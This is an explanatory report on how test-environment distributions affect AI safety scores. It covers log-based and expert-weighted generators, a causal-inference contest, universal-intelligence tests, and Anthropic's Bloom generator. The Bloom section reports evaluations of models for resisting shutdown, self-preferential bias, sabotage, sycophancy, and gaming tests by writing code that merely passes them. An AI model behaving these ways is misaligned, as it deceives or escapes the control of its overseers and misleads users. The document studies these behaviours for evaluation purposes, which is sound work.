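A new product has no records, so people who know the work have to estimate the probabilities. The resulting score gives X's violation rate on the assumption that the office's tasks are distributed as these experts think. Experts can also include events that no log contains yet, such as an attack through a tool the office won't install until next year.

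Their estimates may be systematically off, as an experiment by Sauer and colleagues illustrates. Sauer and colleagues compared four statistical tests on simulated clinical trials, each with two groups of patients and a seven-step outcome scale. They first made up four sets of outcome probabilities, then took 15 more from real trials. To find those trials, they searched the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2017 to 2022 and applied 11 written criteria to the 270 papers the search returned.

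The two groups of patients generally differed less in the real trials than in the invented ones. All four tests therefore tended to detect a difference more often on the invented values, and the gaps between the tests changed as well. This may be partly because some of the real treatments had no effect, but Sauer and colleagues think a systematic difference between the real and invented trials would remain. Someone who invents obstacles for an office agent may likewise invent dramatic ones and end up with a violation rate that real work would never produce.

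Deliberately even coverage means giving each kind of environment the same number of draws, however often it occurs. This lets a tester draw conclusions about each kind and compare them. With 1,000 draws from the usage mix, a tester would see about ten blocked tasks with a deadline, too few to measure X's 30% violation rate there with any precision. If each kind got a third of the draws, the tester would see more than 300. The plain average of those draws would be 10.7%, which is not useful to the office, but the tester can multiply each kind's rate by its weight in the usage mix and add the results to get an overall estimate of 0.57%.

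Whether coverage is even depends on the scale the tester uses. Suppose deadlines range from one minute to 1,000 minutes. If the tester draws them evenly in minutes, about 6% are shorter than an hour. If the tester draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 minutes are equally likely, about 59% are. Both choices count as uniform, but an agent that cuts corners under time pressure would get very different scores.

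Dividing environments into kinds raises the same difficulty. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied environments for training agents that work with images. They argue that task descriptions are a poor guide to how varied the environments are, and instead compared environments by the abilities agents used in them. They identified 72 core abilities in a pool of 200 environments, and a selection of 30 covered all 72. In a safety test, two environments that look different, such as a bank and a library, may present the agent with the same temptation, and an even spread over workplaces would count that temptation twice.

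Most generators will need to take their probabilities from more than one source: records for common features, judgement for events missing from the records, and equal coverage of each kind of environment where the tester wants a rate for each. Readers can tell what the average means only if the tester notes where each probability came from.

### Keeping observed combinations together

A generator can combine values into something unreal even if each one comes from real data, as Sauer and colleagues explain for simulation studies. Suppose a researcher estimates Q parameters, such as the number of patients or the size of an effect, in each of R real datasets. This gives up to R different values per parameter, so a full grid of every combination contains up to R^Q mechanisms. With 15 datasets and four parameters, that makes 50,625 mechanisms, only 15 of which take all their values from a single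 dataset.

Many of the other 50,610 may match no real situation. In the office, for example, the logs may include requests from trainees, decisions that need the board's approval and ten-minute deadlines, but no task with all three. How an agent behaves in that combination matters little to the office, but a full grid gives the combination the same weight as any other.

The alternative is to keep each dataset's values together, so that R datasets produce R mechanisms. Sauer and colleagues expect this one-to-one approach to come closest to the real mechanisms. For the office agent, the tester would draw a whole past task from the logs, with its own obstacle, deadline and supervisor. This preserves every dependence between the recorded features, including those nobody has noticed.

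Combinations of features observed in logs suit claims about how often something happens in use, but a tester can't use them to separate the effects of features that always occur together. Järviniemi and colleagues drew features independently for this reason, so their design suits claims about causes.

Estimates from real data also reflect chance when the sample is small. If no patient in a trial reached one of the seven outcomes, its estimated probability is zero, and it will never occur in the simulation. Likewise, the generator would never produce an obstacle that didn't come up during the month when the office kept logs. Sauer and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum sample size. A tester could also use judgement to give unseen obstacles a small probability.

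Simulation studies based on real data mostly use one or two datasets, usually without a stated reason. Sauer and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of methods for finding genes that are more active in tumours, which had taken its values from a single kidney cancer dataset, and added 13 datasets from other cancers. The kidney data were among the least variable of the 14, and every method did worse on more variable data, so the original choice had probably made all the methods look better than they are. Sauer and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for datasets first, then drawing at random if too many qualify. Similarly, building test environments from the logs of one well-run office could make an agent look better than it is.

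Their simulated trials are also an example of reporting discarded draws. The researchers analysed only artificial datasets in which all seven outcomes occurred, and dropped a mechanism if fewer than 8,000 of its 10,000 datasets passed. By their account, this removed 12 of the 75 mechanisms based on real trials and none of the 20 they had made up. Had they not reported this, readers would not know that the check removed only mechanisms based on real trials.

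### The 2016 causal inference competition

A 2016 competition among statisticians shows what a generator of this kind can add to a few hand-picked cases. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment that had not been assigned at random, so their methods had to correct for differences between the people who received it and those who didn't. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) complained in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* that papers on new methods usually compare them with two or three others, on a few types of artificial data, and that the inventor of the new method usually runs the comparison. In the competition, one group of researchers built the test data and others submitted the methods.

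The organisers took the background variables from a real study of pregnancies in the United States between 1959 and 1974. They chose 58 variables that a researcher might use to study the effect of birth weight on a child's IQ, and kept the 4,802 records with no missing values. Using real records preserved the natural relationships between the variables. They then simulated who received the treatment and the outcomes that followed, so that they knew the true effect.

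They varied several features of the simulated part:

- how the background variables influence treatment and outcome: in straight lines, in curves, or with sudden jumps;
- the share of people treated, about 35% or 65%;
- overlap, meaning whether some untreated people resemble nobody in the treated group;
- alignment, the extent to which the same terms drive both treatment and outcome;
- how much the effect differs from person to person.

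These settings fixed the probabilities with which a program built each mechanism. The program chose terms at random, drew their coefficients mostly from distributions that allow occasional extreme values, and copied each term of the treatment formula into the outcome formula with a probability of about 25% for low alignment or 75% for high. It then rescaled the results so that nearly everyone had between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment. The organisers dropped 139 of the 216 possible combinations of settings as trivial or redundant and generated 100 datasets for each of the remaining 77, or 7,700 in total.

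The competition compared 30 methods. Half were automatic programs, which the organisers ran on all 7,700 datasets. For the other half, people analysed the data themselves, and the organisers gave them only 20 datasets. Two versions of one of these hand-run analyses did best on the 20, but Dorie and colleagues were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from so few datasets.

The 7,700 datasets supported firmer conclusions. Methods that modelled the outcome flexibly, without assuming a particular formula, did better than those that didn't. Four automatic methods stood out. One was BART, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the other three combined several models or chose between them. The organisers had expected different methods to win in different settings, but this rarely happened. After adding nine methods of their own, they calculated how much of the variation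 in error size came from each source. Differences between methods accounted for 37%, differences between settings for 5%, and particular pairings of method and setting for about 4%. The remaining 54% was variation among datasets with the *same* settings. If a researcher compares two methods on only a handful of datasets, the difference between them may therefore be mostly due to chance.

The competition also exposed weaknesses that few papers had examined. Poor alignment was one of the hardest features for the methods to handle. Methods with accurate estimates were also often overconfident. For example, BART's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time.

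These averages still depend on the organisers' choices. The outcome follows a straight-line formula in only 6 of their 77 settings. Ordinary regression handles such data well, so a researcher who mostly meets straight-line relationships would gain less from flexible methods than the averages suggest. All the datasets also use the same 4,802 records, and none has a hidden cause that influences both treatment and outcome, though such causes are a common worry in real studies.

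The form of the generator can also favour some methods over others. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) examined benchmarks that combine real background variables with simulated outcomes, and found that some methods have an advantage because their assumptions match the generator's. For instance, some generators may inherently favour methods based on decision trees. The paper predicts the same problem when a trained model generates the data, because methods similar to that model would benefit. Testers should keep this in mind if a language model writes their environments.

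### What an average over 7,700 datasets hides

The organisers published their generator so anyone could test a new method on the same data. Ten years later, in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the contest's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI programming model, and had it write 20 separate analysis scripts. They ran each script on all 7,700 datasets. The design shows how much a single average can leave out, but the results don't show what current systems can do, because newer models have replaced Codex 5.2.

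Three of the 20 scripts did not run. Eight did reasonably well, with errors similar to those of the middling entries in 2016, though none matched the best. Two had errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome; for comparison, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large. Three more had errors of about 3, 1,160 and 2,573 standard deviations. The average error of the 17 working scripts is about 19 billion standard deviations, which describes none of them. A pass rate would hide just as much, because it would count a slightly too inaccurate script the same as one wrong by a factor of billions.

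The code explained most of the pattern. The eight better scripts all used an existing software package for a method called causal forests. Eleven others tried to program a weighting method from scratch, and Perrett and colleagues found repeated mistakes in them, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the largest estimation error. All five scripts with extreme errors were in this group.

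Each script's own score is also an average, taken over datasets, so it doesn't show where the script failed. The worst script had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 219 billion standard deviations. A single error of 19 trillion on one dataset, with perfect answers on the other 7,699, would produce the same figure, along with an average error of 2.5 billion in one direction, close to the 2.6 billion that Perrett and colleagues report. A reader therefore can't tell from the published averages whether a script always fails or fails on one dataset in thousands. A tester can tell by storing the result for each environment.

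A failure can even make a script score well on a measure. That same script's 95% intervals contained the true effect in close to 95% of the datasets, better than almost all the other scripts, but only because they averaged more than 65 billion standard deviations wide.

The size of the experiment can also make its results look more precise than they are. The experiment ran each script in 7,700 environments, but it ran Codex 20 times in only one, the contest's instructions. Three failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 38%, and running the scripts on more datasets would not narrow that range. To estimate how often Codex writes a broken script for statistical work in general, a tester would have to draw the assignments at random as well as the data.

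## Drawing environments as random programs

The generators so far all start from a list somebody drew up: the features of an office task, last month's conversations, or the variables in a study of pregnancies. A tester who distrusts every such list could generate environments at random instead. Any environment that a computer can run is a program, and a program is a string of symbols, so drawing symbols at random gives every such environment some chance of coming up. This is the broadest environment distribution anyone has proposed. It was proposed for measuring intelligence, not safety, but the work on it shows whether a broad enough distribution can spare testers from having to choose a distribution themselves.

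### Every computable environment at once

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they settled on an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In the form that Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give it, the intelligence of an agent π is

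Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

Here E is the set of all environments μ that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some fixed *reference machine*, which is in effect a programming language.

Like the average violation rate, the formula multiplies the agent's result in each environment by a weight and adds up the products. The weight halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. The weights add up to at most 1 and behave much like probabilities. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

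That preference is strong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of plain text, too few to state the rule that a payment needs two signatures.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but a random sample could be used to estimate it. Computing K is harder. If a tester finds a program that produces an environment, K is at most that program's length. To show that no shorter program produces it, the tester has to run all the shorter ones, and some of them never stop. No general procedure can identify those (the *halting problem*), so a program that has run for a year might still produce the environment later. The tester can lower the estimate of K whenever a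 shorter program turns up, but in general can't know that no shorter one remains.

### A test in an eight-symbol language

Legg and Veness avoided K by drawing programs instead of environments. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs then turn up more often by themselves, and the tester can take a plain average over N draws:

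Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂_i

where V̂_i is the total reward that the agent collected in one trial with the i-th program. The probability of an environment is now the sum over all the programs that produce it, although the shortest one contributes most. Legg and Veness named the result the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ. The method saves an enormous amount of computation. An earlier test that did calculate complexities had to execute over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

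For the reference machine they chose BF, a minimal language by Urban Müller. A BF program works on a row of memory cells. Its eight symbols move a pointer right or left, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop that repeats until the cell holds zero. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Draw symbols at random until the symbol for the end of the program comes up. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number into a cell, so that environments can involve chance.
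2. Delete code that cancels itself out, such as a plus followed by a minus. Discard the program if it lacks an instruction to read or an instruction to write.
3. Use the program's first bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, to decide whether to reverse the sign of all rewards.
4. In each cycle, give the program the agent's latest and earlier actions as input and run it. The first output is the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation.
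5. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle.
6. After a fixed number of cycles, record the total reward and go on to the next program.

For example, a three-symbol program could read the agent's action and write it out twice, once as the reward and once as the observation. The agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest number, or the lowest if the reward's sign is reversed. Every environment is as likely as the same environment with its rewards reversed in sign, so an agent that acts at random gains on average as much in one as it loses in the other. Its expected score is zero, which gives the scale a baseline.

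The 1,000-step limit gets around the halting problem by treating a program that runs too long like one that never stops. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. Discarding the rest removes environments that need long calculations, which changes the distribution, as with the broken office tasks. Legg and Veness tried a higher limit and saw no measurable effect on the scores.

The experiments tested six kinds of agent. Random picks actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores the observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. MC-AIXI builds a model of its environment and plans ahead by simulation. It approximates AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which achieves the highest possible Υ but which no computer can run. Each test used 10,000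 draws, except those of MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation.

In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected, from lowest score to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes the agents had less time to learn and scored lower. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. Attempts to modify it to score as well in short episodes failed. In a separate test, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as Legg and Veness let it plan more before each move, as it should if the test measures intelligence.

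To get more precision out of each draw, they sorted programs into groups by features such as length and drew most heavily from the groups that contributed most to the uncertainty. This stratification made the test roughly four times as efficient. It cut the share of programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40% to 20% and drew more programs of 20 to 40 symbols. They also ran every program as a mirrored pair, once with each sign, which helped the Random agent a great deal but typically gave the other agents less than a 1.5-fold gain.

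Legg and Veness also looked at some of the environments and found that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while by a length of 30 many seemed "quite incomprehensible". This would be a serious drawback in a safety test, where people need to follow what happened, as they can in the transcripts of Lynch and colleagues. If an agent does badly in a 30-symbol BF program, a reader may not understand the situation, let alone know whether it resembles anything the agent will meet in use.

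### Repeating and extending the test

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents closely matched the originals, but MC-AIXI's differed. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of possible actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, and he suggested that the environments may not yet be complex enough to reveal larger ones.

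More recent work has applied the test to agents that learn with neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two such methods with Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training. As with MC-AIXI, the comparison depends on episode length. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) later evaluated deep Q-learning in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*.

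A related test shows more clearly what random environments leave out. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses earlier experiments in which humans and simple learning programs took the same test. Each environment was a small network of cells where two built-in characters, Good and Evil, moved around and left rewards or penalties behind. Humans usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs, so the test failed to place humans and programs on a common scale.

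Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think one reason may be that the test hardly measured social intelligence. In the original design, a random program controlled each of the two characters, but these programs were so simple that they rarely produced any social behaviour. In the version used for the experiments, the characters just repeated a random sequence of moves. Legg and Veness offer another explanation, that the environments had simple random patterns that suit algorithms better than people. On either account, the distribution gave almost no weight to the situations in which humans do well. It would give just as little to the situations that worry safety researchers, such as a colleague who insists on an exception or a manager who can't be reached.

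### A prior against any agent

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so the weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp would make environments that are easy to describe with lists more probable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can completely determine the result. They scale rewards so that an agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1, and consider priors that give every computable environment positive weight.

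Their simplest proof needs only the agent's first action. Suppose that the agent π always begins with action a. Construct an environment ν with a single rule: an agent that begins with a gets a reward of 0 forever, and an agent that begins with anything else gets the maximum reward forever. Now give ν the weight 1 − ε, where ε is as small as one likes, and divide the remaining ε among all environments in their original proportions. Every environment still has a positive weight, so this is a permissible prior. If Υ is the score under the old prior and Υ′ the score under the new one, then

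Υ′(π) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × Υ(π) ≤ ε

while any agent ρ that begins with a different action gets

Υ′(ρ) ≥ (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 − ε

With ε = 1%, the first agent scores at most 0.01 and the other at least 0.99. How well either agent would have done in other environments barely affects these scores. Leike and Hutter state the result for AIXI, so the agent that scores highest under one prior can score near the bottom under another.

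Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), limits this result to agents that don't act at random. If an agent chooses between two first actions by tossing a coin, ν can punish only one of them, and the agent still scores about one half.

Conversely, for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a computer can follow), even one that does nothing, there is a prior under which it scores within ε of the best possible result. If the policy always begins with the same action a, we can prove this by swapping the rewards in ν. An agent that begins with a then gets the maximum reward forever, so it scores at least 1 − ε, and no agent can score above 1.

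Leike and Hutter construct a more elaborate environment, which behaves like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows a chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, it never gets any reward again. They call a prior that gives this environment most of the weight *dogmatic*, because an AIXI agent with such a prior will follow the policy to avoid losing all future reward, unless it expects almost no reward from following it. Such an agent could keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

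Leike and Hutter proved that widening the set of environments to include every computable one increases the influence of the weights. If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it would never score lower, whatever the weights. But in the class of all computable environments, no agent has this advantage over any other. Wherever two agents first behave differently, there is an environment that leads up to that point and then rewards one agent forever and the other never. Any ranking of agents across all computable environments therefore depends on the weights.

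### Are these priors too strange to matter?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a language whose shortest programs describe a trap for one particular agent. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural", but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who started from the probability that one universal machine simulates another and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Leike's thesis, a year after his paper with Hutter, still lists the properties of a natural machine as an open question.

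Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short additional program. Leike and Hutter answer that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement wouldn't prevent much bias. A dogmatic machine with ε = 1% needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the additional program has to describe the favoured policy, so a limit on its length would exclude dogmas about complicated policies but would have more difficulty excluding one in favour of doing nothing.

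Seven bits matter little when a program predicts a sequence by giving more weight to simpler explanations, because changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. In an average over environments, however, seven bits can change a weight by a factor of 128, which is enough to turn the office's 1% of blocked tasks with a deadline into the majority.

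Legg and Veness reply instead that they expect very powerful agents to score well on any reference machine, provided the agents can train on sample environments before the test. An agent that had practised under the hostile prior above would have met ν many times and learned not to begin with a. This is a fair point about intelligence, since the test partly measures the ability to learn. It helps a safety tester less, because good behaviour learned on the test distribution may not carry over to other situations.

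Legg and Veness also have experimental evidence. They varied the number of symbols a cell can hold, the number of observation cells, the order of the two outputs, the discounting of later rewards and the computation limit, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. But these were all variants of BF. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have "only provided one data point", and take some hope from BF being the first and only reference machine they tried. The number of actions did matter in Vadinský's replication, which weakens the evidence slightly. Vadinský and Zeman's later experiment also used BF, so it can't show whether the results would hold in another language.

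The choice of agents also made a stable ranking likely. Freq ignores information that Q-learning uses, so it should do worse under almost any reasonable prior. MC-AIXI, which learns slowly but does well in the long run, did change places when the episodes became shorter. Two safety candidates may well differ in this way, with each better in some situations. The AIQ results suggest that ordinary languages won't produce the absurd reversals in Leike and Hutter's proofs, but they don't show that the ranking of two closely matched systems would stay the same in a different language.

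Legg and Veness consider making the reference machine more realistic, so that the probability of each challenge matches how often it occurs in the real world. They put this off because such machines are much harder to develop. For the office agent, this approach would mean building the usage mix into a programming language, and the tester would still have to find out how common blocked tasks are.

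### Counting violations instead of reward

Much of this carries over when the score is a violation rate. Leike and Hutter's argument about the first action depends on the score being a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, and an average violation rate is one. Take any environment e* and give it the weight 1 − ε, leaving the rest to the old distribution P. The new average is

θ′ = (1 − ε) r(e*) + ε θ_P

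which differs from r(e*) by at most ε. A tester can therefore move a system's score as close as they like to its rate in any single environment. System X from the office example can score anywhere from 0.1% to 30%, depending on the weights of the three kinds of environment.

But a safety tester can sometimes compare two systems without relying on a particular choice of weights, because the safety property is fixed in advance. If one system's violation rate is no higher than another's in every environment, its overall rate is no higher under any weights. Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't allow such comparisons across all computable reward environments, because rewards are part of the environment and any behaviour can be penalized in some of them. The tester also has to report how much of the work each system completed, since an agent that does nothing never alters a record without authority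 and so has a violation rate of zero under every distribution.

Other parts of the AIQ test don't transfer. Reversing the sign of the rewards turns a good action into a bad one, but no similar switch turns a violation into compliance. Without one, the tester loses the mirrored pairs and the baseline of zero for random behaviour. An agent that types at random will rarely manage to transfer money without a signature, so a low violation rate may only show that the agent can't do much. Stratification still works, although the fourfold gain applies to reward in BF programs and could be quite different for rare violations.

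A larger problem is that most random programs give a system nothing to violate. A BF environment takes in numbers and returns numbers, with no payroll records, legal holds or absent supervisors unless the program is long enough to simulate them. Almost any system would have an average violation rate close to zero, so the rate would be very weak evidence of how a system behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm.

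The distribution includes every office that a computer could simulate, but a particular 1,000-bit program has a probability of about 10^(−301), so in practice no sample will contain it. A distribution can therefore cover everything and still fail Kalai's condition that the real world should be a plausible draw.

A clean sample from one language does say something about other languages, but usually very little. Suppose a tester draws environments in language A and sees no violations, and that an interpreter for language B takes c bits in A. Placing the interpreter in front of any B program produces an A program that is c bits longer. Leaving discarded programs aside, every environment therefore has at least 2^(−c) times as much weight under A as under B, and so

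θ_B ≤ 2^c × θ_A

If the interpreter is only seven bits long, a tester who wants to keep θ_B below 1% has to show that θ_A is below 0.0078%. The zero-failure bound then requires about 38,300 draws without a failure at 95% confidence. Interpreters for real languages can easily be thousands of bits long, which makes the bound useless.

A tester can also draw random programs from a different language, whose symbols might stand for "require a second signature", "set a deadline" or "send the supervisor on leave" instead of operations on memory cells. Short programs would then describe recognisable office tasks, most of them with some rule to break, and random combinations could still produce situations that nobody had thought of. The symbols and their probabilities would define an environment distribution, which the tester would have to justify, like any other, from records or expert judgement.

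## Generating environments with a language model

A random program in a well-chosen language might specify an office task with a missing signature, a deadline and an absent supervisor. Someone still has to write the assignment, the files and the supervisor's out-of-office reply, and then respond to whatever the tested agent does. A language model can do this for thousands of environments. It can also choose what the environments are about, in which case the environment distribution is whatever the model tends to write in response to a given prompt. No one has specified this distribution explicitly, so testers can learn about it only from samples.

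### From a description to a score

Anthropic released an open-source generator of this sort, Bloom, in December 2025. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it turns the description of a behaviour into a suite of tests. The researcher writes a *seed*, a configuration file with the description, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as the maximum length of a conversation. Four stages follow:

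1. Understanding: a model reads the description and the examples, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the tested model's standing instructions and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the tested model, improvising the user's replies and the tools' responses. It stops when it has elicited the behaviour or reached the maximum length.
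4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model reports on the suite as a whole.

One of the behaviours is delusional sycophancy, which means going along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. In a typical scenario, the simulated user claims to communicate telepathically with a pet, and the tested model either plays along or brings the conversation back to reality.

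Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours and 16 models. The other three behaviours were self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement), self-preferential bias (favouring itself when it should judge neutrally) and sabotage during a long task. For each pairing of model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 rollouts, or 19,200 in total, using Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage. The *elicitation rate* is the share of rollouts that scored at least 7 out of 10. In Anthropic's published chart, the four rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0% to 43%, and those for DeepSeek V3 from 70% to 91%. The instructions in the sabotage tests told the model to commit the sabotage, so those rates measure whether a model can and will do it on request.

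Nobody knows the true frequency of such behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom indirectly. They created ten altered models by secretly instructing a Claude model to show a quirk, such as writing code that merely passes the tests or becoming steadily more peppy during a conversation. In nine of the ten cases, Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores than the ordinary one. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The check was fairly easy because the altered models' instructions used the same words as Bloom's description of the behaviour. It shows that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but not that it can measure a small difference between two ordinary models.

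To test the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking of the transcripts with each judge model's. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those models.

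Bloom now also has a version built on Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool for exploring a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. This version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours to test. A model writes the scenarios and a scoring guide for the behaviour, an *auditor* model plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores the result. The judge also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the tested model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

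The scenarios are text files, so a tester can read them, delete the implausible ones and reuse the rest for every model. In the original benchmark, each model got its own suites, so part of the difference between two models' results could come from the scenarios. Reusing the files removes that source of difference, but it also makes them a fixed suite, which later models may be trained on.

### Where the distribution hides

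Bloom's ideation model writes scenarios designed to elicit a behaviour, and its rollout model makes further attempts to elicit it. An elicitation rate therefore measures how often the behaviour occurs when a capable model is used to provoke it. If the office asked for tests of unauthorised changes to records, the ideation model would probably write few tasks in which nothing goes wrong. If half of its scenarios had an obstacle and the other half had both an obstacle and a deadline, System X would score 16%, as it did on the hand-picked suite, although its rate under the usage mix is 0.57%.

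The choice of ideation model changes the distribution too. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias, in batches of 100. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. All four models spread their questions fairly evenly over the topics, so comparing topics alone would have missed these differences.

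Other settings also affected the generated questions. Adding one example question from each side of the political spectrum made them more charged overall. Letting the model search the web, with a suggestion to look at the two main American parties' platforms, made them neutral and heavily focused on policy. According to the main text, the ideation model's reasoning effort had no meaningful effect, but according to the appendix, switching off reasoning produced an almost perfect balance across the spectrum. No configuration produced many questions about culture.

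Even a complete list of scenarios doesn't fully specify the environments. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave four rollout models the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, and used the same judge throughout. For the quirk of growing peppiness, the altered model scored about six points above the ordinary one with most of the rollout models, but only one point above it with GPT-5. Since the scenarios were identical, the difference came from how GPT-5 played the other side of the conversation. The same problem arises with simulated colleagues in an office test. A supervisor who gives in after one polite question creates a different environment from one who keeps insisting, even if both come from the same written scenario.

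Rankings can be more stable than rates. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 for the length of the conversation, and 0.38 for the reasoning effort of the model running the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in almost every configuration, but the order of the other three changed.

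Adding variations of a scenario also changes how much weight each kind of situation gets in the test set. For example, Petri Bloom can take five scenarios and add two variations of each, one with a trivial change, such as a different user name, and one with emotional pressure, which can include time pressure. At least a third of the resulting 15 tests then involve pressure, regardless of how common it is in real use.

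Variations also make a sample look larger than it is. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a Bloom suite of fifty tests consists of ten scenarios with four variations each. Fifty independent draws without a violation would put the average violation rate below 5.8% at 95% confidence. In the worst case, where a scenario and its variations always turn out the same way, the fifty tests give only as much information as ten draws, and the bound is 26%. The correct bound will usually lie between the two, and the standard error has to account for the grouping of variations by scenario. Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied little among the variations of a scenario that reliably elicited the behaviour, or reliably failed to, so extra variations of those scenarios add little information.

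A tester can control how often the main features appear by having an ordinary program draw the obstacle, the deadline, the supervisor and the records from stated probabilities, then having the language model write an environment with those features. The tester then has to check that each environment matches the draw, because a model asked for an uneventful task may add a complication. The model's tendencies still determine what happens within each kind of environment. If nearly every obstacle it writes is a missing signature, the measured rate for blocked tasks is in effect the rate for tasks blocked by a missing signature.

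### How repetitive model-written tests are

Language models tend to repeat the same ideas. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) reviews research on their creative output and notes that this output can be fluent and high-quality but still converge on repeated themes and templates. This is expected because a model samples from a distribution that depends on its prompt, training and generation settings.

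In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured the repetition. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, write 200 batches of five exam questions, and cleared the conversation after each batch. They counted two questions as near-duplicates if their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were very similar. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. When the task was to invent sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%. Because the rate differed so much between the two tasks, and neither is a safety test, testers should measure the repetition in their own scenarios.

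An error bar can be correct even when scenarios repeat. Each batch started from a blank conversation, so the batches were independent draws from the same distribution, and common items should recur, as ordinary tasks do in draws from the usage mix. But if a third of the scenarios in one part of a sample repeat those in another, the distribution is narrow. The average may then be very precise but mostly describe how the system behaves in a few situations that the generator produces most often.

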